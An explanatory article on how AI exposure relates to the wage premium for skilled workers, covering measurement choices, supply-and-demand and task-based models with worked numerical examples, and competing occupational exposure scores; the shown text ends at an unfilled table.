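# The wage premium for high skills and its relation to AI exposure

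## What the skill premium is and what AI exposure means

The skill premium is the extra pay that skilled workers earn over less skilled ones. Economists have studied it most closely in the United States. In 1980, American workers with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than those with a high school degree, and by 2000 they earned 79 percent more, according to McKay (2025) in *What happened to the college wage premium?* Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) estimate in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* that larger pay gaps between education groups explain 75 percent of the rise in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, and 38 percent of the rise from 2000 to 2017.

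Katz (2025) notes in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that many people blame technology for this. In the model in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), a faster pace of new technology alone raises the college premium by 32 percent. Computers are the standard example. They follow explicit instructions, so they took over clerical and production work that programmers could write down as rules, while demand rose for people whose work could not be written down that way.

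AI works differently because machine learning systems infer what to do from examples, as Katz notes in slides that accompany the paper. They can therefore write emails or analyse data without anyone spelling out the steps. Much of that work belongs to well-paid jobs. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgul, Fregin and colleagues, 2024) finds in German data that as wages rise, the share of work open to robots falls and the share open to AI increases. It is therefore an open question whether the skill premium is larger, smaller or the same in jobs where AI can do more of the work. The pay gap could narrow if AI takes over graduates' tasks as computers took over clerks' tasks, or widen again if AI makes skilled people more productive.

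### Ways to measure skill

No survey records skill itself, so researchers use stand-ins, and the choice affects the answer.

A university degree is the most common measure of skill. The college wage premium is the gap in average log hourly wages between workers with and without a bachelor's degree. Some researchers use a narrower comparison group. According to McKay, *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) compares graduates with workers who have only a high school diploma. This usually gives a larger premium, because people who attended college without finishing a bachelor's degree tend to earn more than people who stopped at high school.

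Researchers also differ in how they adjust for the make-up of the workforce. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) average pay across groups defined by sex and experience, using fixed weights so that the premium doesn't rise just because graduates become older on average. These differences make it hard to compare levels between series, but changes within one series are safer to compare.

A finer measure is the return to schooling, the percentage wage gain that goes with one more year of education. It is an average, and some years of education can be worth much more than others. Autor and colleagues estimate that the return to a year of college rose from about 8 percent in 1980 to about 15 percent in 2017, while the return to a year of school before college hardly changed.

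German studies can use a measure that belongs to the job and not to the person. Germany's official classification of occupations grades each one by the qualification it demands:

- unskilled: no formal qualification, or a short training
- skilled: vocational training of at least two years
- complex: a university degree or a master craftsman's certificate
- highly complex: a degree plus long professional experience or a further qualification such as a doctorate

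A graduate who drives a taxi counts as skilled by education and not by this measure, which is the required skill level.

People also learn at work. The return to experience is the percentage wage gain that goes with one more year in the labour market. Surveys seldom record full work histories, so economists generally use potential experience, the time since leaving school, which also counts years out of work. A related measure is seniority, a person's rank in a firm. *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), an account by the business school IESE of research on pay since ChatGPT, compares junior with senior employees.

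These measures need not move together, and there is reason to expect AI to affect them differently. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) treats schooling as a rough proxy for knowledge that people can write down and teach, and experience as a rough proxy for judgement that comes only with practice. Generative AI supplies a great deal of the first. The paper finds that in US occupations with high exposure, the return to schooling fell after ChatGPT came out, while the return to the first years of experience rose. So whether AI lowers the skill premium can depend on the measure, even within the same jobs.

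### Log points

Economists usually state pay gaps in logarithms. A log point is one hundredth of a unit of the natural logarithm of wages. For small gaps it is almost the same as a percentage: 2 log points is 2.02 percent. For large gaps the two diverge, and the conversion is

percentage gap = exp(log gap) − 1.

*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a US college wage premium, in logs, of 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. Graduates therefore earned about 87 percent more than non-graduates in 2022 (exp(0.626) ≈ 1.87) and about 78 percent more in 2026 (exp(0.575) ≈ 1.78). If the typical non-graduate earns 20 dollars an hour, the typical graduate earns about 37.40 dollars at the 2022 premium and 35.50 dollars at the 2026 premium.

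That fall is 5.1 log points, or 9 percentage points (from 87 to 78), or a 5 percent drop in the graduate's wage relative to the non-graduate's. All three descriptions are correct, so someone who reads "5" in one article and "9" in another may be looking at the same change. The advantage of logs is that changes add up. A fall of 5.1 log points followed by a rise of 5.1 brings the premium back exactly to where it started, while a 5 percent fall followed by a 5 percent rise does not.

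### What exposure measures

AI exposure measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* defines it broadly as "the potential for AI to interact with a job". *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) uses a narrower measure, the percentage of an occupation's tasks that a tool built on a language model can assist with. Researchers build these scores from patents, expert ratings or language model ratings, and the methods rank some jobs differently.

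Exposure measures potential, so a high score does not mean that anyone in the occupation uses AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. In computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical share was 94 percent and the share in use was 33 percent. Raters had marked the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a human check can all limit the use of AI for a task. The 33 percent covers only one company's product, so it understates total AI use, but the gap is still too wide to treat exposure as a measure of use. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also notes that exposure measures do not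 indicate how likely firms are to adopt the technology.

A high exposure score does not show whether AI will displace workers or complement them, as Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) stress in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. If AI can do every task in a job, the employer may not need the worker, but if it can do only half, the worker may become more valuable by spending more time on the rest. They add that junior workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks than senior workers, so AI can threaten a beginner and help the beginner's manager even when both have the same occupational score.

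Job loss is another step away again. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers after late 2022, and Dominski and colleagues found that occupations whose exposure rose more between 2023 and 2026 did not lose employment overall, though the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average; here it is about 12 points on a scale of 100.)

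Researchers use exposure partly because few surveys ask about AI use, and those that do take time. A better reason is that workers and firms choose whether to adopt AI, and firms that adopt early may already be paying their skilled staff more. Exposure depends on what developers have built, so it is less closely tied to the wages under study. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats use and exposure as complements that answer different questions. In the United States, at least, the increase in exposure that Dominski and colleagues calculate for each occupation correlates strongly with the adoption rates that workers report.

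### Three questions about exposure and pay

Much confusion in this field comes from running together three questions that sound alike.

Anthropic reports that US workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure. The wage data come from the three months before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot have caused the gap. People in exposed jobs are more educated, and jobs that require education pay well.

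Whether pay has grown faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere depends on the period and the country. Özgul and colleagues calculate that between 2012 and 2019, wages of German workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed grew by 2.3 percentage points more in total. For the United States in the years of generative AI, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) find a negative relationship in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, where moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure is associated with 4.9 percent lower wages.

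Is the premium for skill different where exposure is higher? This is the question that matters for the relation between skill and AI, and neither of the others settles it. Exposed jobs can pay more, and their pay can grow faster, without any change in what an extra degree or an extra grade of skill is worth inside them. (The AI-skill premium, the extra pay that employers advertise for jobs asking for AI skills by name, is another thing altogether.)

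### An invented example

Suppose a country has low-skill and high-skill workers, and some workers in each group have jobs with low exposure to AI while others have jobs with high exposure. Over several years their pay grows as follows.

| Pay growth, percent | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill workers | 4 | 6 |
| High-skill workers | 10 | 12 |
| Advantage of high skill, in points | 6 | 6 |

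Pay grows 2 points faster in exposed jobs for both skill groups. High-skill workers have a 6-point advantage in both columns, so exposure makes no difference to the size of that advantage. A newspaper could truthfully report that "skilled workers in AI-exposed jobs saw the fastest pay growth", and a reader would probably conclude that AI favours the skilled, which this table doesn't show.

If high-skill pay in exposed jobs grew by 9 percent instead of 12, the advantage of high skill would still be 6 points at low exposure but only 3 at high exposure. With four groups of equal size, average pay would grow by 7.5 percent in exposed jobs and 7 percent in the others. The averages would differ little because low-skill pay would grow faster in exposed jobs while high-skill pay would grow more slowly.

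These growth advantages are changes in the premium. If high-skill workers began with a premium of 60 log points in both kinds of job, the altered example leaves them with roughly 66 at low exposure and 63 at high exposure. The premium rises in both kinds of job, but more slowly where AI can do more.

A regression puts the same comparison into one equation:

growth = a + b × skill + c × exposure + d × (skill × exposure)

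Here skill is 1 for high-skill workers and 0 for the rest, and exposure is 1 for exposed jobs and 0 for the others. In the original table, a is 4, b is 6, c is 2 and d is 0. With the changed number, d becomes −3 and the rest stay the same. The interaction term d shows whether the relationship between skill and pay varies with exposure. The other coefficients are easy to misread once d is in the equation. For example, c is the effect of exposure on low-skill workers only, and the effect on high-skill workers is c + d, or 2 − 3 = −1.

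Real studies have more categories and finer scales. Özgul and colleagues measure exposure in standard deviations, use unskilled jobs as the baseline, and estimate a separate interaction term for each of the other three German grades. Each term is interpreted the same way. A term near zero means that the grade's pay advantage is about as large in exposed jobs as in others, if the estimate is precise enough to rule out a larger difference.

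The altered example also contains a difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Low-skill pay grew by 6 percent in exposed jobs and 4 percent in the others, a difference of 2 points. High-skill pay grew by 9 percent in exposed jobs and 10 percent in the others, a difference of −1 point. Subtracting the low-skill difference from the high-skill difference gives −3 points, which is the interaction term again.

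Levy Yeyati and colleagues apply this to the return to schooling, which they call a skill price. They take the change in that return in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and subtract the change in the least exposed occupations. If AI raises or lowers everyone's pay in an exposed occupation by the same percentage, the estimate doesn't change, because it measures only changes in the return to schooling.

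The method assumes that without AI, the return to schooling would have moved in parallel in both groups of occupations. But the technology sector, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and US interest rates were rising at the fastest pace in decades. If those events had cut the pay of graduates in exposed jobs more than the pay of their less educated colleagues, the calculation would have counted the cut as an effect of AI.

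Even if the interaction term is exactly zero, AI can change the national premium, because high-skill workers are more likely to hold exposed jobs. If 70 percent of high-skill workers and 30 percent of low-skill workers in the original table held exposed jobs, average pay would grow by 11.4 percent for the high-skilled and 4.6 percent for the low-skilled. The national gap would then be 6.8 points, although the gap is 6 points at each level of exposure. If exposure lowered pay growth by 2 points instead of raising it, the national gap would be 5.2 points.

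## How technology can raise or lower the pay of skilled workers: the models

Economists usually treat the skill premium as a price that adjusts until the mix of graduates and other workers that employers want matches the mix that schools and universities supply. Jan Tinbergen described this in 1974 as a race between education and technology. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) fitted the idea to US data, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used it in a 2008 book to explain American pay gaps across the twentieth century.

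### The race between education and technology

The version that Katz restated in 2025 has two kinds of worker. Skilled workers (S) are college graduates plus half of the people who attended college without finishing. Everyone else is unskilled (U). Together they produce output Q:

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b measure how productive each group is, and α is the share of work activities done by skilled workers. ρ determines how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 1.62, a 1 percent fall in graduates' relative pay leads employers to raise the ratio of graduates to other workers by 1.62 percent.

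The next step assumes that firms pay each worker a marginal product, the extra output that one more worker of that kind brings. Differentiating Q with respect to S and to U gives the two wages, and total output cancels when one is divided by the other:

wS/wU = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(ρ − 1)

In logs this becomes the premium equation:

ln(wS/wU) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b)

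D stands for employers' relative demand for skilled workers. Skill-biased technological change is any technological change that raises D, either by giving skilled workers a larger share of the work (α) or by making them more productive relative to other workers (a/b). A rise in a/b raises D only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, employers need fewer graduates when graduates become more productive, and the premium falls. According to Autor and colleagues, most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 2.5, and their own is 1.62.

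With that elasticity, their figures for the United States make a worked example. All growth rates are in log points a year.

| Period | Demand for graduates | Supply of graduates | Premium: (demand − supply)/1.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1979 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21 | 2.28 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.20 |

The premium rose by about 24 log points between 1979 and 1999. Growth in demand for graduates sped up, but growth in their supply slowed by more. If supply had kept growing at 3.51 log points a year, the premium would have risen by 0.43 log points a year, or about 9 over the two decades. Comparing the years after 1979 with the four decades before, Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the change in the premium's growth to slower growth in supply. Katz's 2025 update puts that share at about three quarters. By this accounting, the slowdown in education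 contributed more to the rise in the premium than computers did.

A weakness of this accounting is that nobody observes D. Researchers calculate it from the premium and the supply of graduates, so it includes everything other than supply that moves the premium. The effects of trade and weaker unions are therefore counted as technology unless researchers remove them. The result also depends on σ. Katz and Murphy estimated it at 1.41 from 25 yearly observations, but wrote that they were somewhat sceptical of an estimate from so few data points that weren't independent of one another. When they tried other values, a σ between 0.5 and 1 implied fairly steady growth in demand, while a moderate or high σ implied a slowdown in the 1970s and a surge in the 1980s. As a check, they measured how far employment had moved towards industries and occupations that use many graduates, which explained about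 a third of the growth in demand that the model required.

The elasticity σ may also change over time. McKay describes evidence that substituting between college and non-college workers has become easier for employers, which would weaken demand for graduates even without new technology that competes with them.

In this model, when σ is above 1, rising productivity in either group raises both groups' wages. But Katz and Murphy found that the real weekly pay of American high school graduates fell by about 4 percent between 1979 and 1987, while that of college graduates rose by about 8 percent. Growth in a and b can't produce that fall. A large enough rise in α can, but that rise only represents a shift of work from one group to the other, without specifying which work moved or why.

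### Tasks that machines take over

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers take over tasks that follow rules, whether mental (bookkeeping) or manual (repetitive assembly). Computers complement people in solving unfamiliar problems and in complex communication, because cheap calculation makes an analyst or a manager more useful. Work such as cleaning or caring for people needs little formal education but is also hard to reduce to rules, so computers had little direct effect on it.

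Routine-biased technological change differs from the skill-biased kind in that its effect on workers depends on whether someone can write down the steps of their tasks. Education matters only through the tasks workers do. The clerks and production workers who lost tasks to computers earned middling wages, so demand for labour fell in the middle of the pay scale and rose at the top. Economists call this polarisation or a squeezed middle.

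*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* attributes 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college labour between 1970 and 1998 to such changes in tasks. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary in 1998 did different work from a secretary in 1970, so a score that treats an occupation as a fixed list of tasks will miss part of technology's effect.

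Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, generalised the idea to any machine that does a task people used to do. The NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company deciding whether people, software or robots should do the design, knitting, accounting and sales. When the company gives a task to a machine, workers lose that task, which is the displacement effect. The machine also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Firms also invent new tasks in which people have the advantage, which is the reinstatement effect.

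An invented economy shows how these combine. It has 100 tasks and spends an equal share of its income on each. Low-paid workers do 20 tasks, middle-paid workers 40 and high-paid workers 40, and each group divides the income from its tasks among its members. Software then takes over 8 of the middle group's tasks and raises total output by 5 percent. The middle group now has 32 of its original 40 tasks in an economy 1.05 times as large, so its pay falls by 16 percent (0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84). Pay in the other two groups rises by 5 percent, so high pay and low pay both rise by a quarter relative to middle pay.

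The displaced group ends up poorer in absolute terms unless output rises enough to make up for the displacement. Here software would have to raise output by 25 percent for the middle group to break even. Katz's slides cite later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which automation between 1980 and 2016 raised productivity only slightly but had large effects on wages. When productivity gains are that small, little offsets the displaced workers' losses.

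If AI instead takes 8 of the high-paid group's 40 tasks, the same arithmetic cuts high pay by 16 percent and raises everyone else's by 5 percent. If firms then create 8 new tasks that only high-paid workers can do, that group has 40 tasks again, the others still have 20 and 40, and the pay gaps return to their original size. Whether AI lowers the skill premium permanently therefore depends on who gets the new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States displacement sped up over the three decades to the late 2010s, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened. Their estimates mostly reflect robots and software, so they are a poor guide to the effects of AI.

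*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) sorts technologies by whether the work is manual or mental and whether anyone can write it down as rules, which helps in comparing them. The predictions in the last two columns follow from the models above.

| Technology | Work it takes over | Skill premium, supply-and-demand model | Skill premium, task model |
|---|---|---|---|
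| Robots | manual, rule-following | rises if demand shifts to graduates | rises, because production workers lose tasks |
| Software | mental, rule-following | rises if demand shifts to graduates | rises, because clerks lose tasks and analysts gain |
| AI | mental, without written rules | rises or falls with whose productivity AI raises more | falls if graduates lose tasks, unless new tasks replace them |

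The supply-and-demand model is of little use for predicting AI's effects because it includes no machines, only workers who become more or less productive. The task model is more useful, but its predictions depend on which of graduates' tasks AI can complete. Katz also cites Autor and Thompson, who found that automation's effect on an occupation's pay depends on whether it removes the expert tasks or the simple ones. For example, software that formats documents gives a lawyer more time for legal work, while software that writes legal arguments does work the lawyer could otherwise sell.

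### A model in which AI replaces skilled workers

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, put robots and AI into one production function and derived a condition for AI to lower the premium. They distinguish three kinds of capital: ordinary machines (K), industrial robots (P) and AI (G). Robots and low-skill workers share one set of tasks, and AI and high-skill workers share another:

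low = β₁U^θ + (1 − β₁)P^θ

high = β₂S^φ + (1 − β₂)G^φ

The economy combines the two sets with each other and with ordinary machines:

Y = K^(1/3) × [β₃ low^(γ/θ) + (1 − β₃) high^(γ/φ)]^(2/(3γ))

The β terms are weights. The other three parameters describe how easily one thing replaces another, and each converts to an elasticity as ρ did. Bloom and colleagues set θ at 3/4, which gives an elasticity of 4 between robots and low-skill workers. They set φ at 1/2, which gives 2 between AI and high-skill workers, and γ at 1/3, which gives 1.5 between low-skill and high-skill tasks.

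They again take each wage to be a marginal product. Dividing one by the other gives

wS/wU = c × S^(φ − 1) × U^(1 − θ) × low^(1 − γ/θ) × high^(γ/φ − 1)

where c is a constant made of the weights. AI appears only in the last factor. More AI makes "high" larger, so the premium falls when the exponent γ/φ − 1 is negative, which happens exactly when φ is greater than γ. In words, AI lowers the skill premium if it is easier to replace skilled workers with AI than with the output of low-skill workers. Robots appear only in the factor before it. Its exponent is positive whenever θ is greater than γ, so robots raise the premium.

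In this model, AI competes with skilled workers, which pushes their pay down. It also makes skilled tasks cheap and plentiful, so the economy can use them in place of low-skill tasks, which pushes low-skill pay down relative to skilled pay. The sign of φ − γ shows which effect is stronger.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with American data on 98.3 million workers without a degree, 58.4 million with one, and $17.3 billion worth of robots. Without AI, skilled workers earn 2.00 times as much as workers without a degree. Bloom and colleagues then add AI worth as much as the robots.

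- Without AI, "high" is 0.95 × √58,400,000, or about 7,260.
- AI adds 0.05 × √17,300,000,000, or about 6,577, so "high" rises to about 13,837, which is 1.906 times as large.
- The exponent is (1/3)/(1/2) − 1 = −1/3, and 1.906^(−1/3) is 0.807.
- The premium becomes 2.00 × 0.807, or about 1.62.

In this case skilled pay falls by about 12 percent and low-skill pay rises by about 8 percent.

Changing φ alone to 1/4 makes AI a worse substitute for graduates, with an elasticity of 1.33. The exponent becomes +1/3, and the same amount of AI raises the premium from 1.93 to 2.07. Only φ and γ determine whether the premium rises or falls, while the weights and the sizes of the workforce affect how far it moves. Neither φ nor γ has a firm estimate for AI. Bloom and colleagues chose φ to lie between 0 and θ, and took γ from a wide plausible range. If the elasticity between the two kinds of task were 2.5,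 the top of the usual estimates for workers, an AI with an elasticity of 2 with graduates would raise the premium.

The size of the effect is even less reliable than its sign. AI worth 17.3 billion dollars comes to 296 dollars per skilled worker. By the model's formula, one more dollar of AI would then add as much output as 0.3 percent of a skilled worker, or about 245 dollars a year if that worker earns 80,000 dollars. No firm would stop investing at such a return, so the table of premiums can't show how much AI it takes to cut the premium by a fifth.

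By the same equations, if the stock of robots doubles while AI reaches 17.3 billion dollars, the premium ends at about 2.08, slightly above where it started. A lower premium need not mean lower pay for graduates. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023) give φ > γ as the condition for skilled wages to fall in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, an earlier version of the paper. That condition is too weak, because AI also raises total output, which lifts every wage. With their parameters, φ would have to exceed about 0.39, not just 0.33, before the first dollars of AI reduced skilled pay. Between those two values, graduates would earn more than before, but the premium would still fall.

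### AI that works alone and AI that assists

Bloom and colleagues treat all skilled workers as alike, whereas in Ide and Talamàs's model people differ in knowledge, which runs from 0 to 1. Every piece of work comes with a problem of random difficulty on the same scale, so someone with knowledge 0.6 can solve 60 percent of problems alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, and each question takes a fraction h of the solver's working time.

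Suppose each question takes half a unit of a solver's time (h = 0.5). A solver whose workers have knowledge 0.6 gets a question from 40 percent of them, so one solver can support 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 workers. If the workers have knowledge 0.8, one solver can support 10. The market therefore sorts people so that the less knowledgeable do routine work, the more knowledgeable handle the exceptions, and the best solvers advise the best workers. Pay rises steeply at the top because a solver can apply the same knowledge to many people's problems.

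Ide and Talamàs model AI as a supply of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge, and assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. They compare two kinds of AI. Autonomous AI can do routine work on its own as well as give advice. Assist-only AI can advise but can't start or finish a job. The table applies their wage formulas to a population whose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with h set to one half. Pay is in units of output. In the last column, "graduates" are the most knowledgeable 37 percent, the share of workers with a degree in Bloom and colleagues' data.

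| Case | Pay of least knowledgeable | Pay of most knowledgeable | Average graduate pay ÷ average pay of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 1.91 |
| AI with knowledge 0.425, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| AI with knowledge 0.425, assist-only | 0.43 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| AI with knowledge 0.85, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| AI with knowledge 0.85, assist-only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.07 |

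Autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable workers because they can cheaply rent AI agents to work under them. An expert who can solve every problem answers the agents' questions and keeps what they produce beyond their rent. Smarter agents ask fewer questions, so the expert can run more of them, but they also cost more to rent. For this expert the two effects cancel exactly, and pay is 1/h = 2 however good the AI is.

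The same technology can lower the pay of the least knowledgeable workers. When AI has the knowledge of a routine worker, the best experts switch to supervising AI, and the least knowledgeable workers get weaker advisers, with knowledge of 0.53 instead of 0.76. These advisers cost less, but not by enough to make up for the weaker advice, so pay at the bottom falls from 0.36 to 0.27. A more knowledgeable AI can advise these workers itself, and at a knowledge level of 0.85 it raises their pay to 0.43.

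Assist-only AI reverses this because of its price. An autonomous agent that can produce 0.85 on its own costs 0.85 to rent, so a worker who takes up half its time pays 0.425 for the help and keeps 0.425. An assist-only agent has no other use, so its rent falls to zero and the worker keeps the full 0.85. Experts lose customers to the free AI and gain no staff. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power stands idle, so a rule that forbids AI to work alone would make pay more equal but reduce output.

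Autonomous AI with knowledge 0.85 also shows why "the skilled gain" can mislead. The most knowledgeable person gains 27 percent, the most of anyone, but the college wage premium falls from 1.91 to 1.73. By the same formulas, people with knowledge below about 0.63 or above about 0.95 gain, while those in between, nearly all of them graduates, lose. Someone who knows exactly as much as the AI sees pay fall from 1.00 to 0.85. With the weaker autonomous AI, the people who lose are less knowledgeable, and the premium jumps to 3.33. So whether the college premium rises or falls depends on how much the AI knows as well as on whether it is autonomous.

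Most real systems fall somewhere between the two kinds. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements as evidence that firms already treat generative AI as a weak autonomous worker. In that study, postings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release, while postings for executives rose. Rising interest rates and the shrinking technology sector could explain part of that shift too. Ide and Talamàs also note that the same AI can count as weak in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where the threshold for becoming a solver is lower.

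The model's conclusions change under more extreme assumptions. If AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose from it. If computing power exceeded the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed, and wage comparisons would not capture most of the harm.

### Three assumptions that may not hold

All these models take the supply of skill as given while technology changes. That is reasonable over a few years, since each year's graduates are a small part of the workforce, but over decades people respond to the premium. If AI lowers relative demand for graduates by 10 log points, an elasticity of 1.62 implies that the premium falls by 6.2 log points. If fewer young people then go to university, and the relative supply of graduates ends up 5 log points lower than it would have been, the premium falls by only half as much. A small long-run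 change in the premium could therefore accompany a large change in the number of people for whom a degree pays. Bloom and colleagues leave the choice of education for later research.

The assumption that AI replaces only skilled labour matters more, because the result in Bloom and colleagues' model depends on it. AI also does work that needs no degree. Ide and Talamàs mention that the payments company Klarna automated more than 700 customer service jobs with OpenAI's models. If half of the model's 17.3 billion dollars of AI does high-skill tasks and the other half does low-skill tasks alongside the robots, the premium falls from 2.00 to about 1.96, compared with 1.62 under the original assumption. In the model, AI spread evenly over both kinds of task would do little to the skill premium, even if it transformed every job.

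The oldest criticism of these models is that they assume pay equals marginal product. *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (Institute for New Economic Thinking, 2025) argues that employers set salaries by their own rules and, when conditions worsen, cut hiring rather than pay. Institutions also affect pay. Autor, Goldin and Katz themselves attribute the unusually large fall in the premium during the 1940s to strong unions, tight labour markets and wartime pressure on wages. According to Katz's slides, accounting for the minimum wage shrinks the puzzling slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s.

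The objection matters for AI because it changes where the effect would appear in the data. If AI reduces demand for graduates by 5 log points and pay is free to move, the premium falls by about 3 log points and graduates keep their jobs. If employers won't cut salaries, the premium doesn't change and the ratio of employed graduates to other workers falls by 5 log points. Wage data would then show no effect of AI, and the whole effect would appear in hiring, most likely among people looking for a first job.

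## Which workers are exposed to robots, software and AI

A technology's effect on the skill premium depends on whose tasks it can do, which researchers usually measure with exposure scores. On almost all of these scores, exposure to AI rises with pay. But the scores differ considerably on which well-paid jobs are exposed, so workers counted as exposed in one study can be in the comparison group of another.

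### Webb's patent scores

The scores that Özgül and colleagues use for Germany come from the economist Michael Webb, who compared two bodies of text. Patents describe what inventions do. O\*NET, a US government database, describes what people in each occupation do, in about 20,000 short task statements. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measures how far the two overlap. For AI, the steps are:

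1. Select AI patents by keyword. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* puts the pool at 16,400 patents.
2. Pull pairs of a verb and its object out of the patent titles. A title like "Detecting cracks in turbine blades" gives "detect crack". The pool yielded 8,000 pairs.
3. Group pairs with similar meanings, and work out how large a share of all the pairs each group makes up.
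4. Pull pairs out of the O\*NET task statements in the same way, and score each task by how common its pair is among the patents.
5. Combine the task scores into one raw score for each occupation.
6. Rank the occupations and turn the ranks into percentiles.

Webb then repeats the procedure with robot patents and with software patents, so every occupation gets three separate scores.

This invented example has two jobs with three tasks each. The weights show how much each task matters in the job. The last column is for a different method, described below.

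| Job and task | Weight | Share of AI patent pairs, percent | Language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: detect defects in parts | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Inspector: record measurements | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspector: discuss results | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office assistant: draft letters | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Office assistant: schedule appointments | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Office assistant: greet visitors | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

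The factory inspector's raw score is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.35, and the office assistant's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If 90 percent of occupations score below 1.35, the inspector is at the 90th percentile.

That 90 is a rank, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 90 percent of an inspector's work. Özgül and colleagues note that even a score of 100 would not mean that the technology can do the whole job. Since Webb ranks the occupations separately for each technology, some of them must rank near the top for each one. The percentiles therefore show which jobs are most exposed to each technology, but not whether AI threatens more work than robots do.

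The scores also date from before ChatGPT. A patent-based score reflects what inventors were patenting at the time, and in the 2010s AI was much better at finding patterns in images and measurements than at writing text.

### Abilities, tasks and records of use

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans start from what people need to be able to do. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, describe the method and reuse it for robots. Felten and co-authors took a list of AI applications from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and had people rate how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral expression or finger dexterity. Adding up an ability's ratings gives its relatedness to AI. A job's exposure is then an average over its abilities:

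exposure = Σ (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

O\*NET rates how important each ability is to a job and what level of it the job requires. The formula divides by the job's total requirements, so the score depends only on the mix of abilities. If a senior lawyer needed every ability of a junior one at twice the level, the two would get the same score. Felten and co-authors express the scores in standard deviations from the average occupation. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the scores run from −2.67 to 1.53 across 774 occupations. Felten and co-authors later made a version for language models alone.

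Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors judge whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) calls this the most influential task-level measure of exposure to language models. In the preferred version, a task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if it needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. With the weights in the invented example, the office assistant scores 0.65 and the inspector 0.15, which reverses Webb's order. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods cover different kinds of AI, such as camera systems that find cracks and chatbots that write letters.

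The ratings by Eloundou and co-authors reflect the language models of early 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude by matching conversations to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic derives an occupational measure from it that counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Use gets full weight when people hand over the whole task and half weight when Claude assists them. Computer programmers have the highest share of their work covered, at 75 percent, compared with 67 percent for data entry keyers. About 30 percent of US workers score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and lifeguards.

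Eloundou and co-authors had rated as feasible 97 percent of the tasks that appeared in Claude conversations, which gives some support to their ratings of 0 (not feasible).

### Where the rankings disagree

Computing jobs rank at or near the top for exposure on every method. The methods disagree most about factory and office jobs. The next table compares the German results using Webb's AI score with Felten and co-authors' language-model score for US jobs, as Sartor and colleagues report it.

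| Group of jobs | Webb's AI score, Germany | Language-model score, US (standard deviations from the average) |
|---|---|---|
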